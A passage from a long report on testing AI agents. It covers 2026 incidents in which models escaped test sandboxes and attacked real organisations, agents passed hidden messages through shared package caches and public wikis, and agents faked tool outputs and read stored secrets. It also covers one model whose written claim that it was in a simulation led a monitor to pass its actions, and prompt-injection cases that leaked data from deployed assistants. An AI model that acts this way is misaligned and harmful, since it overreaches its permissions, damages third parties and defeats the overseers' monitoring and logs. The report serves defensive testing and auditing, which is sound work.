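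Anthropic's researchers re-ran each model from points in the transcript of its attack, sometimes after changing the information it had received. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. The original had the same evidence, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain its conclusion.

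Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Listing the permitted targets in the prompt might therefore have prevented the incident with Opus 4.7, but the results for Mythos 5 give less reason to think this would have worked for that model. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that their written reasoning was misleading, and describes what it found as weak evidence.

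This is all consistent with the engineering explanation. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Similarly, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that UK AISI's agents attacked real targets, since the institute had given them open internet access and switched off the classifiers. On this view, the failures were preventable, and testers should secure their environments properly.

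The engineering explanation is harder to apply to OpenAI. Its engineers had blocked direct internet access and put a controlled service in between. Many companies would have considered this careful work, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had already lost control of the same service once, less than two weeks before the agents reached the internet again. It has since removed the service from that research environment.

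OpenAI now advises testers to assume that models can find new vulnerabilities. It also points out that environments keep changing, and that several seemingly harmless changes can combine to create a security gap over days or weeks. Anthropic now argues that secure infrastructure will never be enough on its own, and that Claude should behave appropriately when the infrastructure fails.

Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what other agents did. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that agents in ordinary use could influence one another in the same way through email or shared documents. Stronger containers would not help, because the agents would be exchanging messages through services they had permission to use.

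The two sides largely agree that a sealed network would have prevented these incidents, but they disagree about how long testers can rely on isolation as models improve. Testers have to find every route out, because thousands of agents with plenty of time need only one to escape. Relying on models to behave well has the same weakness. Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of its 43 runs at UK AISI, but the other nine still led to a serious incident.

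Evidence published since September has strengthened the case that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. UK AISI and Anthropic each released a further analysis of the institute's incident on 23 October. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment", a harsher judgment than it had reached about its own tests in July. Anthropic also accepted that the faulty instructions had made the exercise very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

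METR is also investigating the four Anthropic incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement, starting in September, that the two organisations could extend. METR's researchers can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but it covered the company's use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December, so the public account still rests mainly on Anthropic's own work.

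### Realism and the risk of internet access

UK AISI left internet access open to make the test realistic, since a test without it could underestimate what a model would do in an attacker's hands. The institute says open access and disabled classifiers were common practice in tests of leading models. When the incident was disclosed, Anthropic did not criticise the institute's decision. In a statement that appears in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely.

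Internet access can also make a test less accurate, because answers found online inflate a score. The agents in OpenAI's tests went to Hugging Face for material about the test they were taking. Running the same models on the same exercise with and without internet access would help show how much of any increase in score comes from useful tools and how much from published answers.

Realistic details inside the sandbox carry their own risk. Anthropic points out that security exercises often imitate real organisations closely, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left the exercise. The problem is worse if an invented name is already in use. If the appliance company invents a parts supplier for its closed copy and doesn't notice that a real shop has the same name, an agent that gets online by mistake could find the shop's website and attack it, believing it to be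 the invented supplier. Checking each invented name beforehand is easy, and it helps even when the network boundary fails.

As described earlier for allowlists, most websites also accept data, so testers can't easily compromise by letting agents read the web but not change anything on it. In one case on Willison's list, OpenAI agents doing web research spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis, although their web access was supposed to be controlled. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI agents had edited some of its pages and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. In October, *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

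Not all of these agents were taking security tests, but any test with web access has the same problem. Saved copies of the necessary pages are safer because nothing an agent writes to a copy reaches the real site. However, the agent can use only the pages that somebody saved in advance.

UK AISI still allows internet access, but its staff must now justify it for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer controls to its simulated networks, as it had already done for its other evaluations.

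## Logging and what audits of the logs have found

Anthropic found the breaches in Irregular's test environments only afterwards, by searching stored transcripts. OpenAI needed records from several systems to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. What testers can learn after a run depends on what they choose to record, where they store it and how long they keep it.

### The records an auditor needs

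A transcript covers only what the model read and wrote, so an auditor also needs records from the other parts of the system.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| API requests and outputs | What the model received and returned, including any use outside the planned runs |
| Transcript | How the run developed and what reasoning the model wrote down |
| The harness's log of tool calls | Which calls the harness carried out, and what came back |
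| Network flows | Which systems exchanged data, when and how much |
| Host events | Which programs started, which files changed and who gained administrator rights |
| Identity events | Which account or key someone used, and for what |
| Model and configuration versions | Which model ran, with which safeguards and network rules |

These records overlap, so an auditor can check one against another. Suppose the appliance company's support assistant pays a fraudulent refund during testing. The transcript shows the model calling the refund tool, the harness's log shows whether that call ran, and the stand-in payment service logs any instruction it received. If the transcript shows a successful refund but the payment service has no matching entry, one of the two records is wrong.

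In the 2026 incidents, every alert that the testers' own systems raised came from records other than transcripts. UK AISI's came from network traffic. OpenAI's three alerts were about a network scan, the failure of its package mirror and unusual use of internal accounts. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and not on research workloads such as these tests.

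Repeating part of a run requires the exact model version. Anthropic could re-run its models from points in the transcripts only because it still had those models, including one it had never released. A product name is not precise enough to identify the version. The model in Anthropic's January incident was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a copy saved during training), and it may have behaved differently from the version customers later used.

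### Matching records from different systems

The harness generates a random identifier when a run starts and attaches it to every model request, tool call and temporary key, so an auditor can collect everything that belongs to that run. Without the identifier, the auditor has to match records by time and content, which is slow when thousands of runs overlap.

Timestamps from different machines can be reliably compared only if the machines' clocks agree. If the harness's clock is 90 seconds ahead of the payment service's, a refund that goes out 20 seconds after the tool call will appear to have gone out 70 seconds before it. Machines avoid this by regularly synchronizing their clocks with a common time server. In a sealed environment, that server has to be inside the boundary, because reaching one outside would require another external connection.

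Matching is harder between organisations because they have no common labels. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. No single match would have proved much, but together they showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

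### Protecting the log from changes

An agent with administrator rights in a container can alter any log stored there. Testers therefore need to collect records from outside the sandbox, through the harness, the network proxy and the host, and send them to storage that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. If the sandbox sends entries to a log server, the agent can reach that server too and perhaps use it to relay traffic.

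Hash chaining makes later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and the log server computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version that starts from 0, the server multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
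| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Look up order 4471 | 7 × 0 + 4471 = 4471 | 471 |
| 2. Refund $60 | 7 × 471 + 60 = 3357 | 357 |
| 3. Close ticket 208 | 7 × 357 + 208 = 2707 | 707 |

Suppose someone later changes the refund to $600. The second calculation now gives 3897, so the fingerprint should be 897, but the log still has 357, which shows that something was changed. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could replace the later fingerprints too, but the chain would then end in 487 instead of 707. Testers can catch this only by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach. They can also use that copy to detect whether entries were deleted from the end of the log, because the shorter chain would still be valid on its own.

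The toy rule has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find false entries that also end in 707. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed a log entry since the server stored it, but not whether the entry was true when it was stored. In the transcripts of OpenAI's incident, METR and Redwood Research found some falsified tool outputs but no successful edit of the source records. Because hash chaining addresses only such edits, an auditor looking for false outputs has to compare the transcript with records that the agent did not produce, such as host events.

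### Privacy, secrets and retention

The appliance company's customers are invented, which keeps most personal data out of its logs as long as the agent stays inside the sandbox. If a model downloads real people's data, as Opus 4.7 did, the transcript records any of that data its tools display. This limits what a developer can publish. Anthropic decided to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but said in July that it had to withhold the others to protect the affected organisations.

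Passwords and keys also end up in logs, because programs print them in error messages and agents print them while exploring. Deleting them all would make the log safer to share but harder to use, since an auditor could no longer see that the same key appeared in two places. A compromise is to replace each password or key with a hash computed using a secret number that only the auditors hold. Identical keys still produce identical hashes, but nobody can log in with a hash. The secret number prevents a thief from hashing a list of likely passwords and looking for matches.

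Testers have to keep models from reading old records as well as from changing them. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's runs regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

Keeping less log data reduces these risks, but it can destroy the evidence of an incident. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, more than six months later. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the transcript of that incident would already have been gone.

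### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 12 among the provisions the Commission proposed to delay. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

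Even after those dates, the logging rules will not apply to most sandbox tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Act could cover a trial of a high-risk system on real applicants but would not cover a test with invented applicants in a closed copy. The appliance company's assistant is probably not high-risk in any case.

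Article 55, which already applies, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not specify which logs they must keep.

A company's monitoring can lead to legal action even when no rule requires it to keep logs. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

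California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Recording, detecting and acting

A log prevents harm only if a person or program detects a problem in it and then acts. In the 2026 cases, this process failed at different points.

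| Case | Activity began | Testers noticed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | January, with further incidents from April | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | 25 July | 28 July | The institute stopped every run within an hour |
| OpenAI's tests after it rebuilt the package mirror | 8 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
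| OpenAI's agent in an Australian government service | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |

As far as the public accounts show, recording mostly worked, since each organisation could later reconstruct much of what its agents had done.

Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harmful runs. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1% sample only about a 6% chance.

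The harmful runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations described in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the day it started looking and identified three incidents the next day.

In the UK AISI incident, agents had been acting outside the test's scope for three days before the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test then began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The alert came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no monitor built to follow the test. Since the test allowed internet access, general monitoring could pick out only traffic that looked unusual. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than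 212,000 messages according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

OpenAI had several early warnings and did not act on them strongly enough. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a network scan. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package mirror both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue, and agents kept administrator control of the mirror for another week.

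When cyber tests resumed on the rebuilt mirror, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which shows why a log needs protection even from someone who has taken over the surrounding system.

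In the Australian case, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a Medicare statistics service while researching public spending on medicines, not during a security test. OpenAI discovered the break-in during the wider review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that OpenAI then took a month to tell the government, in an email to a public address. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's apology and lists activity that the review found at three more Australian public bodies.

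OpenAI did not learn of a fifth case, at a state parks service, until the end of September, though it believes this case also happened in June. This time, it notified Australia's cyber security agency after a 48-hour internal review.

### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic's July review covered only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To find those runs quickly, Anthropic used AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting files for METR. The missed transcripts included the fourth incident, so the review did not find it even though it was looking for the right behaviour.

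Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case that was similar or worse.

People could not have done the second stage by hand. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. An AI reviewer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 1,000 would still leave staff about 9,200 false alarms to check.

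Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. A run whose transcript showed no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models and might share some of their misjudgements. The result does not rule out less serious cases. In August, Anthropic reported that a separate review of recent internal tests had found that models used several sandbox misconfigurations, though no model had compromised an outside system.

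Investigators can get details wrong even with a complete transcript. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two statements in its newer report. The malicious package had been public for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several.

### Stopping a run in progress

Reviewing logs after a test can show what happened and help testers warn victims and improve the next test, but it cannot undo an attack. Live monitoring can stop an attack before it happens, although the monitor has to assess each action before the later parts of the run have happened. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

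Anthropic also ran several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents to see which would have caught them.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Product classifiers for cyber misuse | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's automatic approval mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
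| Review after the run | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged only because the model had described the harm |

The product classifiers did well because they reacted to the instructions at the start of each run, which openly describe a hacking exercise. They would therefore have blocked the legitimate part of the test too, which makes them useless in this kind of test. The approval mode was instructed to allow intended hacking exercises, so it was prone to allowing the research model's attack, which looked like one.

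A monitor needs to know the scope of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell their monitors the scope, to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes out of scope.

The review after the run found that Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the model's actions as harmless. When Anthropic hid the written reasoning from the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, because the monitor flagged only the research model's own written account in that model's transcript. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would probably have caught all three incidents but also produced more false alarms.

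In a few trial runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after the approval mode denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, and these were also blocked. The new live monitor ends the run, so the model can't make further attempts.

These tests have the advantage of hindsight, because Anthropic built the live monitor after the incidents it was tested on. The results also do not show how often the monitor would interrupt a harmless run. OpenAI similarly claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert had already reached the security team on 27 June, and the run continued.

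OpenAI has also tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases from its internal use of a model. It found that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that the actions they missed were all of low severity. One missed case included failed attempts to get into other employees' machines, so another reviewer might have rated its severity differently.

OpenAI's new response rule deals more directly with the failure in June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

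If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the runs would have paused by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule would have been too slow for some earlier steps. On 11 July, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and had shared production credentials with other agents by 05:04, 26 minutes later. Only an automatic block could reliably have stopped a sequence that fast.

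### What outside auditors can see

Developers choose what to log, what to search and what to publish, so an outside check depends on how much access they give. METR and Redwood Research had limited access when they investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two of their six days on site. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. METR and Redwood Research explain that their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. They therefore could not assess the decision of 27 June or the response on 19 July.

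Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

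On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, along with records of how the company intervened. METR will assess monitoring and alignment, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

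Critics point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for these assessments, which it expects to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

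Access to staff and chat matters for an audit of detection and response. A transcript can show what an agent did on 27 June, but the reasons for letting the run continue are more likely to be in the on-call staff's messages or memories. Apollo may have trouble using such evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

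Outsiders can sometimes audit agents' activity using records that the developer does not control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce studied tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently made through a public web-scanning service. Transluce found attempts to probe three websites for weaknesses in May and June, and similar activity as early as March. It linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

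Transluce's count may be too low because the service also allows private scans, which Transluce could not see. The service's records contain only the agents' requests, not the prompts or reasoning behind them. Transluce would need OpenAI's logs to see those, and Mother Jones reports that Transluce's new agreement covers only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

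## When outputs reach downstream systems

Testers take logs out of the sandbox for people to read, so the program that displays a log is also a downstream system. If the model wrote an image link into its transcript, and an auditor opens the transcript in a viewer that loads images automatically, the auditor's computer will contact the address in the link. This can happen even when the sandbox works correctly, because a sandbox limits where code runs and what that code can contact, but not how an output affects the programs and people that read it elsewhere.

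An attacker can reach downstream systems through a model's outputs without breaking into the inference server, and without the model escaping its sandbox. For example, when Mythos 5 published a malicious package, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

### How an output causes harm

Some outputs cause harm because a program interprets them as code or as markup, the text that tells a program how to display a page. If the support assistant's reply contains an image link, the reader's browser may request the image as soon as the reply appears. That request includes the whole address, including any customer data the model put in it. A database might also run an output as a query, or a server might run it as a command.

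OWASP, a security nonprofit, lists improper output handling among the main risks in applications built on language models. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as failing to sufficiently check and clean a model's output before passing it to other components. Users can influence the output through their prompts, so OWASP compares this weakness to giving them indirect access to those components.

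An output can also trigger a tool, such as one that makes payments. The tool may work as its developers intended but carry out a bad instruction. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, whatever caused the model's error. It names three root causes, all of which could apply to the appliance company's assistant. The assistant would have excessive functionality if its refund tool could also change a customer's bank details, excessive permissions if its lookup tool could read every customer's orders, and excessive autonomy if it could pay any sum without confirmation.

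Finally, an output can persuade a person or instruct another model. If the assistant writes in a ticket that a supervisor has approved a refund, an employee may pay it, or a second model that sorts tickets may treat the sentence as an instruction. A filter that looks for code will not flag that sentence.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 list on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, although the entry now also covers terminals and programs that automatically fetch what an output links to. A vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest, so the fall does not mean that anyone measured a lower risk. The vote and the incident data differed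 most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data.

### One response in three test designs

Suppose a tester plays a criminal who buys a $60 kettle and hides instructions for the assistant in the delivery note. The assistant looks up the order and reads the note. It then calls the refund tool for $900, sends a chat reply with an image link that contains another customer's email address, and leaves a message for staff saying that a supervisor has approved the refund.

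The company can run this test with simple stand-ins that only imitate the downstream systems' replies, full replicas that run the same software as the real systems, or a connection to the real systems.

| Part of the response | Stand-ins | Full replica | Real service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $900 refund | The fake payment service replies "paid" | The company's payment software accepts or refuses, but no money moves | Money moves unless a limit stops it |
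| Image link with an email address | The fake chat page saves it as plain text | The chat page requests the image from a recording server inside the sandbox | The request goes to an outside server |
| Note about a supervisor's approval | A script closes the ticket | Volunteers decide, knowing that it is a test | The staff on duty decide |

The stand-ins keep the whole response from reaching the real systems, so the company learns that the model obeyed the delivery note but not how those systems would have handled the result. The test overstates the danger if the real payment system would refuse to refund more than the customer paid. If the real chat page would load the image, a tester who only checks whether data left the system will understate the danger.

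The company could build the real systems' rules into its stand-ins, but only the rules its staff know about. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found a flaw that such stand-ins could easily have missed. They tested OpenClaw, a personal agent, with real messaging accounts. Instructions that a stranger posted in a group chat succeeded in all 15 cases with each of five models. When OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model, it gave them the same label as messages from its own user, whereas it labelled tool results as tool results. A stand-in that delivered the chat messages as tool results would have hidden the problem.

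A sealed full replica also keeps the response from reaching real systems. It shows whether the payment software checks the amount and whether the chat page loads outside images, so the company can fix any flaws before release. The results hold only while the replica matches the production systems. The company cannot copy systems that belong to others, such as its bank's fraud checks or its customers' email programs.

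Testing those requires a connection to the real service. The model's response then leaves the sandbox, so the testers depend on limits they set in advance. Zhao and colleagues used test accounts for email and chat, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They could then check sent mail and transaction records to see whether an attack had worked. The appliance company could similarly send refunds only to a tester's card and cap them at a few dollars. But if the cap blocked the $900 refund, the company would not know whether the payment system's ordinary rules would have blocked it too.

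The company can do this last step without a live model. It can save the malicious response from an earlier test and send exactly that text to the real payment system, with invented customer data in the link. The testers then know in advance what they are releasing, whereas a live agent could try something else after a refusal.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty that Reflection, Beam's developer, sponsors with other AI developers. The bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws in production software, and it covers prompt injection against production agents.

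### What left deployed assistants

Researchers have repeatedly made deployed assistants leak private data through channels that the products permitted. The newest cases come first.

| Case | What could leave | Channel | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLeak, Microsoft Copilot (December 2026) | Sensitive data from a mailbox | Teams, a service that inspects saved files, and the code sandbox's network connection | Microsoft fixed all three flaws between mid-September and mid-November |
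| ChatGPT (September 2026) | Email from a connected Gmail account | A package service that different users' containers shared | OpenAI closed the path |
| Claude (July 2026) | The user's name, home city and employer | The tool that reads web pages | Anthropic stopped the tool following links in pages it had fetched |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Emails, security codes and files | Bing's image search | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
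| Superhuman (January 2026) | Content from dozens of emails | Google Forms | Superhuman issued a fix |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | Sales contacts' details | Images from a trusted domain that had expired | Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the agent's links |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Any data in Copilot's context | The address of a link or image | Microsoft issued a fix |

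EchoLeak and ReLeak show how a fix for one downstream program can leave others exposed. Aim Labs (2025), which discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, called it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, one that needed no specific action from the victim. Microsoft later restricted which sites a browser could load images from when it displayed Copilot's replies.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that this rule applied only to the browser. Teams and the file-inspection service also handled Copilot's output, and both could still contact outside addresses. In the third ReLeak flaw, the network boundary around Copilot's code sandbox failed, so code inside could connect directly to the internet. A company that tests how its chat page handles an output therefore needs to run the same test on every other program that reads it.

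Several of the leaks passed through reputable services that kept or forwarded whatever they received. In the Superhuman case, Willison (2026) traces the leak to a rule that allowed images from a Google domain, which also hosts forms that store submitted data. Varonis, the security company that found SearchLeak, reported that Bing's server fetched an address that the attacker had chosen and that contained the stolen data. These cases resemble the earlier Claude Cowork flaw, in which the permitted destination was Anthropic's own file-upload service.

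Testing in a sealed replica would probably miss such leaks unless its copies of Google Forms and Bing behaved like the originals. It would also have missed the Salesforce flaw, which depended on who owned a domain name on the real internet.

The ChatGPT leak involved the same kind of service as the package mirror in OpenAI's July incident. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that different users' containers could not contact one another directly but could leave data in the shared service. Researchers at Check Point used the service to send instructions to another account's agent and collect the results. Meanwhile, the agent answered its user's question normally.

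Two cases from August 2026 began with a malicious link. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a single link could make the Rovo assistant leak company data until Atlassian fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a similar attack that also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers. PromptArmor separately found, in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, that Rovo could leak support tickets and internal documents even when an organisation had restricted web search.

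In another case, an agent ran its own output as code. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the security company Salt Labs sent an email to an account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus turned part of the email into a program, ran it, and only then warned the account's owner. The program was harmless, but the warning would have come too late to stop a harmful one. Manus's developer has since patched the flaw.

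Security companies, many of which sell protection against such attacks, found most of these flaws. The cases are good evidence that leaks were possible, but not that they were common. Cato AI Labs found no sign that criminals had used the ReLeak flaws, and Aim Labs knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak. The severity of a known flaw can also be disputed. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* notes that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click a link. Its score in the US vulnerability database was 7.5, based on a judgment that no user interaction was necessary.

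### Prompt injection in controlled studies

Controlled studies give success rates, which the individual cases cannot. The largest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), relied mainly on stand-ins for real systems. It reports a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models across 41 scenarios. In the scenarios about general tool use, another model or a set of prepared replies imitated the tools' results. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

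All 13 models failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they occur in real use. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time.

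An employee who reads only the assistant's final answer may see nothing wrong. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that an attack's visibility depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. An agent that pays a fraudulent refund and then answers the customer's original question can appear to have only answered the question. The payment would appear in the tool log, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

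*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to a replica. Agents carried out 40 realistic programming and administration tasks with working software in closed containers, where files and command outputs contained hidden instructions. Across 19 models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Fixed checks of the container's final state and the actions taken gave a lower average of 15.4%. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

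In the LivePI tests, which used live services, attack success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates also varied widely by channel. Claude Opus 4.6 followed injected instructions in 2% of email cases, none of the local document cases, and all of the group-chat cases.

The studies behind these three sets of figures used different models and attacks, so the figures can't be used to compare test designs. They do show that one model can be safe in one product and vulnerable in another. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 had a similar result. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface with safeguards on, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

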